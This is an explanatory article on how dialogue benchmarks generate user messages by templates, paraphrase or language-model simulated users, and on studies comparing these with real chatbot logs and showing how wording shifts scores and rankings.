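# Why template-generated dialogue benchmarks misrepresent real conversations with AI, and what has been tried instead

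## How dialogue tests are made, and what makes one realistic

A dialogue benchmark is a standard set of conversations that developers use to test chatbots, voice assistants and other conversational AI. Each item supplies the user's side of a conversation, the system writes the replies, and a program, a person or another AI model grades them. In many benchmarks, a program or a language model (the kind of text-generating AI used in ChatGPT and its competitors) wrote the user's side without any input from actual users.

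The simplest tool for the job is a template, a fixed sentence with blanks, or slots, that a program fills. Take "Book a {cuisine} table in {city} for {number} people". With ten cuisines, ten cities and eight party sizes, the program prints 10 × 10 × 8 = 800 test items, among them "Book a Thai table in Tokyo for 6 people". It can grade all of them too, because it chose the values: the system passes if its booking contains Thai, Tokyo and 6. But the 800 items have one sentence structure between them. A system that reads the sentence correctly once will probably read it correctly every time, so the test covers its vocabulary of cuisines thoroughly and its grasp of how people ask for tables hardly at all. (If the party sizes run from one to eight, a hundred of the items also request a table "for 1 people".)

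Someone who wants dinner might instead type "somewhere nice near the station tonight, 4 of us, one veggie". That message leaves out the cuisine and the city, and it adds a condition the template has no slot for. The argument over generated benchmarks is about whether such differences change a system's score, its ranking, or the conclusions we should draw about its abilities.

### Four ways to write the user's side

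Filling in templates is the oldest method covered here. *Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog* (Bordes, Boureau and Weston, 2016) used it to make the bAbI dialogue tasks, a set of simulated restaurant bookings. For each customer, the simulator picked a cuisine, location, party size and price range at random, then assembled a conversation from 43 sentence patterns for the customer and 20 for the booking bot. The customer had at most four ways of saying any one thing, and the bot had only one.

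*Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, a critique by de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020), includes one of the finished dialogues. A customer asks for a British restaurant in Rome for eight, then changes the party to six, Rome to Bombay, British food to Italian and moderate prices to expensive ones. The customer makes each change in a separate message, and after each one the bot asks in the same words whether there is anything else to update. The critics attribute this to template authors writing a sentence for each conversational move separately, which leaves the moves disconnected and makes it hard to produce pronouns that refer to an earlier message.

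Paid workers can improve the wording. *Building a Conversational Agent Overnight with Dialogue Self-Play* (Shah, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2018) describes a framework for this called Machines Talking to Machines. A developer supplies a list of slots and a database. A user bot and a system bot exchange moves in code, such as "inform(date=tomorrow, time=evening)", until the booking is complete or the exchange hits a length limit. A grammar turns each move into a stiff template sentence. A crowd worker, someone who takes small paid jobs online, reads the whole outline and rewrites it line by line. Two more workers check that each line has kept its meaning, and a line is dropped if either objects.

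In *Towards Scalable Multi-Domain Conversational Agents*, Rastogi, Zang and colleagues (2019) used much the same design for the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, which has over 16,000 training dialogues about flights, hotels, banks and other services. They added a rule that workers must repeat every slot value exactly, so that a program could find a value, such as a city, by searching for its name. The rule also excludes misspelled cities and descriptions like "where my sister lives". In both projects, the bots determined what the customer wanted and the order in which it came out, and the workers changed only the wording.

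Language models can now write the whole conversation. *LLM-Driven Multi-Turn Task-Oriented Dialogue Synthesis for Realistic Reasoning* (2026) describes a system in which a model-driven user agent starts from a description of a scenario, takes a series of actions in it, records the experience and then discusses it with an assistant agent. The dialogues are meant to test reasoning about implicit information, which is facts about the user's situation that the user never states and a reader has to infer.

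Templates, paraphrased outlines and model-written scripts all yield generated dialogues: the user's messages exist before the test begins, and nothing the tested system replies can alter them. A simulated user removes that restriction. Here a language model plays the user live and reacts to whatever the assistant writes. τ-bench, which Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, cite as an example, has a model pose as an airline or retail customer, to find out whether the assistant sticks to company policy. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, describe a loop of two alternating random draws. In simplified notation:

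$$u_t \sim U(b, s, h_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim A(k, h_{t-1}, u_t)$$

At step $t$, the simulated user $U$ writes a message $u_t$ based on a briefing about the user ($b$), a writing style ($s$) and the conversation so far ($h_{t-1}$). The assistant $A$ writes its answer $a_t$ based on its own information ($k$), the same history and the new message. The information in $b$ and $k$ has to differ, because an assistant that started with everything in $b$ could finish the job without asking any questions, and there would be no conversation to test.

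Many simulated users are ordinary assistant models prompted to act as customers. Others, such as UserLM, are user models fine-tuned (trained further) on messages that real people typed.

### Why test builders choose them

Known answers are probably the biggest attraction of templates. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2026) presents BOULDER, a travel benchmark whose templates are much more advanced than those of 2016 but work on nearly the same principle. The researchers wrote a base conversation for each of eight tasks, with placeholders for trains, times and prices, and had a language model paraphrase it. A program fills the placeholders with fresh values from a database, so a script can verify the final answer. Fresh values also help against contamination, the problem that a model's training data may include old test items.

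Builders also want control over what the test covers. Shah and colleagues complained that crowd workers who converse freely may skip interactions the system has to handle, or give all their requirements in a single message, which they considered unrealistic, although a real user might well do that. With the two bots, the developer gets "all and only expected" behaviours. Shah and colleagues conceded that this limits the conversations to those engineered into the user bot. They thought this acceptable for preparing a consumer chatbot for launch, after which it should learn from its actual users, but they acknowledged that complex interactions matter for benchmarks aimed at human-level dialogue. Their argument therefore supports using the method to start a product more than using it to evaluate one.

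Automated methods also save time and money. The whole Machines Talking to Machines process can finish in under eight hours. Dou and colleagues paid about $10,000, at $20 an hour, for 909 conversations between people and nine models, and estimated that their simulated users cost less than 3% as much as human evaluation. Human tests are also hard to repeat. A second round draws on a different pool of users, so two systems tested months apart don't face the same test. A generated dialogue is identical each time, and a simulated user at least runs from the same instructions.

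Privacy is the remaining reason. Companies rarely release logs of what customers typed, because they want to protect those customers and because the logs are valuable, as de Vries and colleagues pointed out. The problem is acute in some fields. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests how models handle high-risk mental health conversations, uses a model to play the patient for up to 20 turns (a turn is one message by one party).

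### From bAbI to current practice

Bordes and colleagues built bAbI to find out where systems that learn from data break down, not to represent real customers. Hand-written rules can score 100% on its simulated tasks. The researchers wrote that the design gave them "perfect control" but did not guarantee that good performance would carry over to real conversations, so they also tested their models on about 4,000 chats from a real restaurant concierge service.

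Two years later, *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) put people on both sides of the conversation. One crowd worker played a tourist in Cambridge and another played a clerk, who searched a database through a web form. The name comes from the "Wizard of Oz" research method, in which a person does the work of a machine that doesn't exist yet. In total, 1,249 workers contributed to 10,438 dialogues. Budzianowski and colleagues warned that when bots converse with bots, the naturalness of the result depends entirely on how engineers set up the bots. Their own workers chose the wording, but a program generated the tourists' goals, including any changes of mind. A tourist might be told to find a four-star hotel with free wifi, then an Australasian restaurant in the same area, or a British one if there was none.

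Tests built around booking tasks cover only a small part of what people use general-purpose chatbots for. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions written by hand, with ten in each of eight categories such as writing, coding and maths. The follow-up question is the same whatever the model answered the first time. A language model, called an LLM judge, scores the replies.

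By late 2026, models can fill nearly every role in a test. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, the small OpenAI model GPT-4o-mini writes the opening requests and the context that the user will hold back. Language models also play the user, check and fix the user's messages, and grade the result. Where no stored tool output exists, a simulator supplies it. To evaluate the user's side, a human annotator picked the better message in each of 120 pairs. Because both messages in a pair came from the simulated user, the study can show which one people prefer but not whether either resembles something a person would type.

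*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks of all kinds, not only dialogue, from leading conferences up to 2024. It found that 31.2% used language models to generate data and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. These percentages are approximate, because agreement was moderate (0.524, where 1 is perfect) when two reviewers coded the same article.

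### Collections of real conversations

The obvious alternative is to use logged conversations that people had with an AI system for their own purposes. A benchmark whose items come from these logs is a log-based test. Three public collections supply much of the raw material.

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected conversations from two free online chatbots, one running GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other GPT-4. Anyone could use them without an account after agreeing to the collection and sharing of the transcripts. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) drew on a free website with 25 models, where visitors could talk to one model or to two side by side, including anonymous pairs in Chatbot Arena. Visitors consented through the terms of use. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered conversations that people had already shared through public links, rather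 than hosting a chatbot. The researchers searched the Internet Archive for these links and copied the pages with an automated browser.

| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | ShareChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2023 to April 2024, later extended to July 2025 | April to August 2023 | April 2023 to October 2025 |
| Conversations | 1,039,785, later 4,743,336 | 1,000,000 | 142,808 |
| Systems | OpenAI models | 25 models, about half of the conversations with Vicuna-13B | ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude |
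| Mean length, in message-and-reply pairs | 2.5 in the first release | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Each record holds, besides the text | Model, time, scrambled IP address, country and state, browser details, toxicity labels | Conversation ID, model, language, moderation labels | Depending on platform: time, model version, cited sources, visible reasoning, code |

The larger WildChat figure comes from *WildChat-4.8M-Full* (2025), which describes a release that includes toxic conversations and requires permission to download. None of the three datasets is a random sample of AI use. Ai2, which hosts WildChat, says its chatbots drew mainly developers and IT people. Many LMSYS visitors came to compare models, and ShareChat contains only conversations people chose to share.

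The collections are also hard to combine. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) uses both WildChat and ShareChat, and cautions that comparisons between them are confounded by differences in collection method, geography and model version. A ShareChat record may include the sources that a search assistant showed its user. WildChat lacks these, but its hashed IP addresses let researchers link conversations that may come from the same person.

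### Resemblance, scores and rankings

Content validity is the degree to which test items resemble the situations the test is supposed to represent. Natural wording is only part of it. De Vries and colleagues give the example of a well-known dataset of questions about photographs, which was partly motivated by the needs of blind people. Its builders asked sighted workers to write questions that would stump a smart robot, so the questions were in people's own words but didn't arise from the needs of blind people.

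Reading dialogues one at a time cannot show whether the whole set is realistic. Each of a thousand simulated customers may be believable even if all of them are polite, but a thousand real customers would include some rude ones. This is why Liu and colleagues compare whole distributions of real and simulated behaviour. *K-Bench* attempted something similar by comparing its generated patients with 1,151 turns from real users. Those turns came from only 50 spoken conversations with a single AI system called Amanda, so they are a narrow basis for judging what distressed people type into a general chatbot.

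Whether a test's scores are accurate is a separate question. They are accurate if, for example, an assistant that completes 90% of the bookings in a generated test also completes about 90% of those that customers ask for. A company needs accurate scores to decide whether to release an assistant to the public, but to choose between two assistants, it only needs the better one to score higher.

That weaker property is rank agreement, the degree to which two tests put the same systems in the same order, whatever the scores. Researchers often measure it with Spearman's rank correlation,

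$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of systems and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of system $i$ (the formula assumes no ties). Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. Suppose four assistants score 92, 88, 81 and 70 on a generated test and 71, 64, 58 and 40 with real customers. The order is the same, so $\rho = 1$, although every score on the generated test is more than 20 points too high. If the top two changed places, $\rho$ would be $1 - 12/60 = 0.8$.

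Matching results don't show that the test items are realistic either. Liu and colleagues observe that people who validate simulated users often check only whether the outcomes match those from real dialogues (concurrent validity) and leave out content validity. Outcomes can match by accident. A simulated customer who writes more clearly than real ones but makes harder requests might produce the right score for today's assistants because the two errors cancel. A new assistant that handles hard requests better, but not unclear ones, would then improve more on the test than with real customers.

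## How generated user messages differ from real ones

One way to test a simulated user is to give it a task that a real person brought to a chatbot, then compare its messages with the person's. Liu and colleagues did this with their realsim framework. They collected 1,000 English conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M in which a person sent at least four messages about a single task. The conversations cover 16 domains, from cybersecurity to song lyrics. A language model summarised each task in under 20 words (for example, creating a résumé for an accounts assistant), and a simulated user brought the same task to the chatbot GPT-4o-mini.

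The study tested seven simulated users. One was UserLM, the model fine-tuned on real users' messages, and the other six came from prompting GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3 with two personas each. The generic persona was "a human user". The informed persona matched the task, such as "a newly diagnosed adult with type 2 diabetes" for a conversation about managing diabetes.

The comparison has eight dimensions: length, language (readability and vocabulary), errors, what users asked for, the feedback they gave, the emotions they showed, what they disclosed about themselves and what they seemed to know. For the dimensions that sort messages into categories, Liu and colleagues report the total variation distance between the real distribution $P$ and the simulated one $Q$:

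$$TV(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{x} |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

Suppose 80% of real messages contain no feedback, 5% contain praise and 15% a complaint, while the simulated figures are 50%, 45% and 5%. The gaps are 30, 40 and 10 points. They add up to 80, and half of that is 40. So 40% of the simulated messages would have to change category before the two sets matched. (The halving corrects for double counting, since each misplaced message makes one category too large and another too small.)

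The table gives the main results, with distances as percentages. Words per message is the average number of words per conversation divided by the average number of user messages.

| User's side | Words per conversation | Words per message | Errors | Feedback distance | Disclosure distance | Emotion distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 150 | 21 | 9.17 | | | |
| UserLM | 90 | 12 | 10.77 | 6.7 | 22.7 | 3.0 |
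| GPT-4o-mini, generic | 418 | 60 | 2.06 | 45.4 | 49.6 | 18.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, informed | 524 | 83 | 2.95 | 45.3 | 77.7 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 659 | 131 | 9.91 | 27.5 | 58.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.2, informed | 2,102 | 300 | 6.52 | 27.3 | 91.5 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 3, generic | 309 | 72 | 2.00 | 27.6 | 57.9 | 11.9 |
| Gemma 3, informed | 412 | 79 | 1.98 | 25.4 | 89.0 | 10.3 |

Every prompted model wrote at least twice as much as the real users, and GPT-5.2 with an informed persona wrote 14 times as much. This happened even though the prompt explained that people make typos, tend to be lazy because typing takes effort, and spread information over several messages. (It also warned the models not to overdo it.)

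UserLM wrote too little, at 90 words, but this is partly because Liu and colleagues followed its developers' advice and regenerated any message longer than 25 words. Real users' messages averaged 21 words, so many of them probably exceeded that limit.

All three prompted models wrote more when given an informed persona, which describes the simulated person in more detail than a generic one, but what they disclosed was less like what real users disclose. Simulated users often brought up invented relationships, past activities and plans for the future. UserLM, at least for job applications, instead left out the past clients and coworkers that real applicants mention.

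As most people would probably expect, a grammar checker flagged far fewer errors in messages generated by GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 than in real ones. But GPT-5.2 with the generic persona had a higher error score than real users (9.91 versus 9.17), so generated text isn't always cleaner. If the score counts errors per conversation, as the description of the method suggests, GPT-5.2 still made fewer errors per word, because it wrote more than four times as many words.

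Prompted models also praised the chatbot much more than people did. A better chatbot may explain some of the praise, since the simulated users all talked to GPT-4o-mini and the real users talked to older chatbots. It is probably not the main reason, though, because UserLM also talked to GPT-4o-mini and its feedback came within 6.7 points of the real pattern. Only some models expressed too much joy. The emotions in GPT-4o-mini's messages were 19 points off the real pattern, while those in messages from GPT-5.2 with an informed persona were closer to it than UserLM's.

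The requests also differed. Real users mostly wanted facts or finished text, while simulated messages were more often requests for advice on how to do something. When the topic was a job application, GPT-4o-mini tended to generate questions about improving a résumé, whereas people told the chatbot to write one. A benchmark made up of requests for advice measures a different skill from one made up of requests for finished text.

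People write more about some subjects than others. Most simulated users match these differences badly, which averages over all 16 domains also hide. The correlation between real and simulated word counts across domains was only 0.42 for UserLM and ranged from about −0.02 to 0.26 for the prompted models.

### Behaviour across 24 simulated users

In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with more models and fewer kinds of task. They gave 24 simulated users the goals of real WildChat users who wanted code or a piece of writing. A language model then described each user's behaviour under six headings, including politeness and how the user made requests. The researchers converted the descriptions to vectors, grouped them into 500 clusters, and measured how much real and simulated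 users differed in their distribution across the clusters.

The main measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical. Two groups of real users with similar goals differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The closest simulated user on coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.246, and the closest on writing, UserLM, by 0.411. A simple classifier given only the vectors distinguished real from simulated users with 91% to 99.6% accuracy, depending on the model.

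On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced some unhelpful-looking behaviour, such as rejecting a proposed solution or asking for an alternative. But it didn't reproduce the terse, businesslike, commanding manner of many real users, and it added greetings, farewells and enthusiastic thanks that few of them use.

The size of this gap depends on what is compared. When Mehri and colleagues compared the raw conversations instead of the behaviour descriptions, the divergences were small. They argue that the raw comparison mostly reflects shared subject matter, which seems right, since each simulated user had the same goal as its real counterpart. In a separate check, 15 people saw three behaviour descriptions at a time, two from one cluster and one from another, and picked out the odd one 86.7% of the time. So the clusters reflect differences people can recognise, but a divergence of 0.25 is meaningful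 only for this way of describing users.

Politeness seems to be a more reliable sign of a simulated user than wordiness. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that simulated customers on τ-bench were both verbose and uniformly polite. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), by contrast, simulated and human users wrote about the same number of words per message, but 39.2% of the simulated messages contained polite phrases such as "please", thanks or an apology, compared with 19.9% of the human ones. The difference matters most when something has gone wrong. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) found that real users were often confrontational about failed services and late deliveries, while simulated users stayed courteous.

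### Phone calls, text chats and counselling

Other comparisons use conversations between two people. These are weaker evidence about how people type to a chatbot, but they include spoken conversations, people who have known each other for a long time, and people in distress, all of which the public chatbot logs cover poorly.

*Why Synthetic Isn't Real Yet* (Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar, 2025; published as *Mirage*, 2026) compared real contact-centre calls with generated transcripts in English, Spanish, French and Canadian French. It tested five generation methods on 17 metrics of tone, language, interaction and conversational flow. Each method used a summary of a real call, its sequence of topics, and the form on which a reviewer had assessed the agent. The basic prompt also asked for hesitations and speech-recognition errors. The generated calls were still smoother and more positive in tone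 than the real ones.

| | Real calls | Generated calls |
|---|---|---|
| Turns with "interactional" disfluencies | 15–30% | 1–6% |
| Turns with positive sentiment | 5–6% | 15–25% |
| Turns in formal language | 15–20% | 40–50% |
| Calls with excellent coherence | 50–60% | Nearly 90% |

Devanathan and colleagues then measured how much the difference matters in practice. They used a tool that reads a transcript and answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent verified the customer's name. An optimiser improved the tool's prompt using either real transcripts or generated versions of the same calls, with identical questions and answers. On 4,184 test questions from 756 other calls, the prompts tuned on real transcripts reached a macro-F1 (an accuracy score that gives "yes" and "no" answers equal weight) of 0.664, compared with 0.598 for those tuned on the best generated transcripts.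 The gap was larger in the other languages than in English.

That experiment used generated dialogue to develop a tool, not to rank finished assistants. But it shows that the stumbles and bad moods missing from the generated dialogue, or something that goes with them, carried information the tool needed.

In *REALTALK* (Lee, Maharana and colleagues, 2025), ten recruited Americans aged 18 to 25 messaged each other for up to 21 days, each with two partners. They used informal words such as "imo" and "dunno". On average they sent 2.31 messages in a row before the other person answered, and one run reached 68. Half of the replies came within about two minutes, but one took almost 28 hours. Most dialogue tests can't represent these runs of messages or delays, because the two sides just take turns.

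Lee and colleagues compared real participants' chats with LoCoMo, a set of similarly long conversations between characters played by language models. The generated characters were close from the start, stayed mostly positive, and responded with great empathy to nearly everything. The real participants became close gradually and showed a wider range of emotions. They also differed more from one another, and the average empathy score does not measure this variation.

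The comparison has limits, starting with its small sample of ten young people. They were told to send at least 50 messages a day, keep the talk friendly and share personal stories, so their conversations were somewhat staged. They were also talking to each other, and someone who tells an acquaintance about a bad day expects sympathy, which few people feel they owe a chatbot. REALTALK is therefore better evidence about how models portray people in general than about how they portray chatbot users.

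In *CounselTraj*, Qi and Inaba (2026) divided each counselling session into five equal stages and measured the length of the client's messages in each. In KokoroChat, a Japanese collection of text sessions, clients began with short messages, wrote longer ones in the middle and became brief again towards the end. Generated clients tended to start with their longest messages and write shorter ones as the session went on. They also gave fewer short answers and more often reported feeling better or asked for advice.

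The human data here are acted too, since trained counsellors played the clients in KokoroChat. One Chinese collection keeps real counsellors' messages, but a language model rewrote the clients' messages to protect their privacy. Those clients resembled the ones in the fully generated sets, so the early outpouring appears even when the counsellor's half of the conversation is real.

### Reacting to the other speaker

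A generated user can have a believable tone and a believable ending and still not respond to what it hears. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, tested this on ten collections of counselling and support dialogues. Their reference was ESConv, 1,300 chats between people seeking help and trained peer supporters. They calculated

$$I(X_t;\, Y_{t+1} \mid Y_t),$$

where $Y_t$ is the help-seeker's current level of distress, $X_t$ is what the supporter does next and $Y_{t+1}$ is the help-seeker's distress afterwards. The quantity is the amount of extra information that the supporter's move gives about the next level of distress, once the current level is known. It is zero if the person's mood would have followed the same course whatever the supporter did. The researchers also corrected for the stage of the conversation, because two speakers who both cheer up near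 the end will seem to influence each other even if neither is listening.

In ESConv, the supporter's choice of strategy carried 0.039 bits of information and the supporter's emotional tone 0.019. In dialogues written by GPT-4o, the figures were 0.007 and 0.001. Gong and colleagues then rewrote the prompts to ask for the missing qualities. The overall shape of the conversations improved, with recovery beginning 38% of the way through instead of 26%, compared with 56% in real conversations. Responsiveness barely changed, with the two figures reaching 0.013 and 0.002. They repeated the exercise with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none closed even 15% of either gap.

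The real values are also all small, and the prompt experiments used only 100 conversations per version. Still, this fault could distort a test more than a lack of typos, because a clumsy assistant and a skilful one would do equally well with a simulated patient who recovers on schedule.

### Why generated users write this way

Generated messages differ from real ones partly because the generator starts with the whole goal in its prompt, while people often discover what they want as they go or assume that the chatbot will ask. For *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 3.5 9B write a user's request for the goal "Assemble a piece of flat-pack furniture". The message was almost an outline of the answer, asking for help with reviewing the manual, organising the parts and tools, and going through every step so that the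 furniture would be correct and secure. A real person would be more likely to ask about a specific problem, such as a screw left over at the end.

The same thing happens in search. In *CASTLE* (2026), generated queries for places to stay included many attributes because the generator worked from a detailed description of each listing.

Models also don't experience the effort of typing. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) suggests this effort as one reason why real search queries are shorter than generated ones. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), 8.8% of real queries to a Danish service were single words, against 0.2% or less of generated ones. The realsim prompts show that telling a model about the effort is a poor substitute for having it experience the effort. A hard word limit does shorten messages, as it did for UserLM, but it gives the model no guidance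 on what someone in a hurry would leave out.

Generated messages also differ from real ones because most simulated users are models trained to be assistants. Developers train these models to be thorough, helpful and cooperative, and prompting them to play a user does not remove those habits. To look for the habit inside a model, Jeong and colleagues had it reflect on 720 real conversations, once from the user's perspective and once from the assistant's. They subtracted the model's average internal activity for the assistant's perspective from its average for the user's, which gave them a direction representing "user rather than assistant". They then added this direction to the model's internal activity while it wrote.

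Weakening the model's assistant habits made its requests shorter and more casual, and they held back more information. On a scale from 1 to 5 for resemblance to real users, the average score rose from 1.51 to 3.76, higher than the same model scored when prompted to write like a user. Strengthening those habits lowered the score to 1.05. This is good evidence that an assistant's habits cause some of the difference between generated and real messages. The intervention is less convincing as a fix, because in simulated maths tutoring it exaggerated the behaviours the model was instructed to show, by an average of 17.9 percentage points compared with real students.

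Other results fit this account. In a preliminary test, Mehri and colleagues found that a small Qwen model resembled real users more closely before its assistant training than after. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (2026) reports that generated talk between children and adults is too long and too grammatical. It also reports that a moderate amount of fine-tuning on real transcripts brought a small model much closer to natural speech than prompting brought a much larger one. If this account is right, models can write like ordinary people, and the usual way of prompting them is at fault.

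### Probable text

Even an assistant that imitates a user well writes by choosing likely next words, which favours ordinary responses over odd ones. Wu and Khatua, in *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, ran into this problem while building HumanLM, a Stanford project that trains models to respond like particular people. They compared real comments on Reddit posts with comments generated by GPT-4o-mini. One post asked whether social media and politics were ruining the reader's life. The model's comments agreed or disagreed, for much the same reasons each time. Some real commenters did the same, but others mocked the question, and one argued that ignoring politics is a privilege.

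To measure the difference, they had a third model, Qwen3-8B, calculate how predictable each comment was:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the comment, and $p$ is the probability Qwen gave each token based on the ones before it. The score would be about −0.7 if every token had a probability of one half, and about −3 if every token had a probability of one in twenty. GPT-4o-mini's comments fell in the same narrow, high-probability range as Qwen's own output, even though the two models come from different companies. Human comments were less probable, and their scores varied much more.

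Wu and Khatua also trained two models with the same algorithm and the same computing power, one on 10,000 generated responses and the other on about 10,000 real ones. The reward, which measured how similar the model's response was to the one in the data, rose steadily on the generated responses and hardly moved on the real ones. A developer who had only the generated data would have concluded that the method worked.

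Some of that contrast may come from the reward. If people react to a post in twenty different ways, even a perfect model of the crowd will usually fail to match the one comment in the data. The model may therefore still have learned something about people despite the flat curve, but its progress on generated responses did not predict progress on real ones. Wu and Khatua limit the conclusion to their own case and suggest that more varied prompts, or a few real examples as seeds, might produce better data.

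Switching between models won't give a test builder much variety if the models tend to produce the same text. The best-known evidence that they do is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which sampled 50 answers per question from each of 25 models, using 100 open-ended questions based on WildChat. It then measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical. In 79% of model-question pairs, the answers from that one model had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

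Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these numbers lack a proper baseline. Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of unrelated answers, around 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference, but any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs of answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that between 20% and 32% of them passed the 0.8 mark. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but much less than Jiang and colleagues' comparison implied.

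The original study also did not ask people the same questions. In Schaeffer and colleagues' sample, 80.5% of the models' metaphors about time used a river, a comparison people have made since antiquity. The critics ran a small pilot to collect human answers, but abandoned it as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Both studies examine models' answers, so they are only indirect evidence about user messages. Mehri and colleagues offer more direct evidence from 24 simulated users. The divergence between simulated users was below 0.10 in 30% of pairs, but none had a divergence from real users below 0.246. Mixing two of the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, reduced that divergence only to 0.226 on coding. UserLM was the least like the others, perhaps because it learned from people.

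### From different text to different scores

Liu and colleagues warn that tests with simulated users may make chatbots look better than they are. This is reasonable, because a cheerful customer who volunteers every detail should be easier to serve than a curt one who doesn't. But realsim compares simulated messages with real ones, and Liu and colleagues did not grade how well the chatbot handled either.

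The effect could also be zero or reversed. An assistant that already understands misspelled words won't do better when the spelling is correct. A 300-word generated message may make the task harder by obscuring a request that a person would have put in ten words. Measuring the effect requires an experiment that keeps the task fixed, changes only how the user expresses it, and grades the replies.

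## Experiments that change the form of a question and keep the task

When the task, the model and the grading stay the same, any difference in scores comes from the form of the question or from chance, and repeated runs reduce the role of chance.

Most benchmarks present each item in one wording, but a user would rather know how often a model succeeds across the many ways people might put the same request. Examples in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) show how much a score on one wording can differ from that success rate. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, answered multiple-choice maths problems in their original wording and in seven rewordings with the same meaning. It got a problem about complex numbers right in the original wording but in only two of the rewordings. It got another problem, which gave √(x+2) = 2 and asked for (x+2)², wrong in the original wording but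 right in all seven rewordings. A benchmark that used only the original wording would count the first problem as a success and the second as a failure, although the model solved more versions of the second.

Researchers can summarise performance across wordings as average accuracy or as the share of questions a model answers correctly in every wording. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering each of four wordings correctly, and its errors are independent. Its average accuracy is 95%, but its chance of getting all four right is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. The second figure is lower because the standard is stricter, and it doesn't mean that any wording is harder than the others.

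### Restaurant bookings, templated and real

An early sign that form matters came from the bAbI restaurant tasks. Bordes and colleagues trained several methods to choose the booking bot's next reply from a list of thousands. The best was a memory network, a neural network that stores earlier messages and looks up the relevant ones before choosing. On the two simplest templated tasks, collecting a customer's requirements and updating them, it was right at least 99.9% of the time. (It managed only 74.9% when it had to offer restaurants in order of rating, and 59.5% when it had to supply phone numbers and addresses.)

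The table gives the percentage of correct replies on full templated bookings, on spoken bookings that real users made with a machine, and on the chats from the concierge service.

| Method | Templated bookings | Spoken bookings | Concierge chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 4.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Copying the reply from the most similar past example | 57.1 | 21.9 | 13.4 |
| Word embeddings | 75.4 | 22.6 | 14.6 |
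| Memory network | 96.1 | 41.1 | 16.7 |

The concierge figures come from lenient scoring, which gave a method credit if the right reply was among its top ten choices. On the spoken bookings, the memory network didn't get any conversation entirely right.

The templates don't account for all of this large drop. The spoken bookings involved 91 cuisines instead of 10. The bots in the recordings also misheard people and asked for details in no fixed order, so even a model that understood the customer perfectly would have struggled to predict the bots' next reply. *Challenging Neural Dialogue Models with Natural Data* (2017) similarly argues that the real dialogues are more complex in both wording and task. Bordes and colleagues trained the methods separately on each dataset, so the drop can't be due to training only on templates.

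The four methods also finished in the same order on all three datasets. Bordes and colleagues concluded that their simulated tasks could serve as an effective proxy for real ones. That conclusion is reasonable for choosing between methods whose scores differ this much, but 96.1% would have been a very poor forecast of performance with real customers.

*Effects of Naturalistic Variation in Goal-Oriented Dialog* (Ganhotra, Moore and colleagues, 2020) came closer to a controlled experiment. They kept the customers' goals and added ordinary conversational behaviour. A customer might check whether the bot could help before making a request, tell it that it had misunderstood, or ask for more detail about something it had offered to do. They took nine such patterns from a catalogue for chatbot designers, wrote rules to insert them where they would fit, and checked a fifth of the results by hand.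 They graded only the bot's replies from the original test, not its replies to the added messages.

| Model | Correct replies, original → expanded | Fully correct dialogues, original → expanded |
|---|---|---|
| GLMP | 99.2% → 87.2% | 88.5% → 12.7% |
| BossNet | 97.8% → 90.4% | 67.2% → 37.9% |

The second column falls much further because a single wrong reply makes the whole dialogue count as wrong, and a full bAbI booking contains about 18 bot replies. If errors were independent, 99.2% accuracy per reply would leave 0.992¹⁸, or 87%, of dialogues free of errors, and 87.2% accuracy would leave about 8%. The ranking of the models also reversed, so a developer who chose between them on the original test would have picked GLMP, which did worse on the expanded one.

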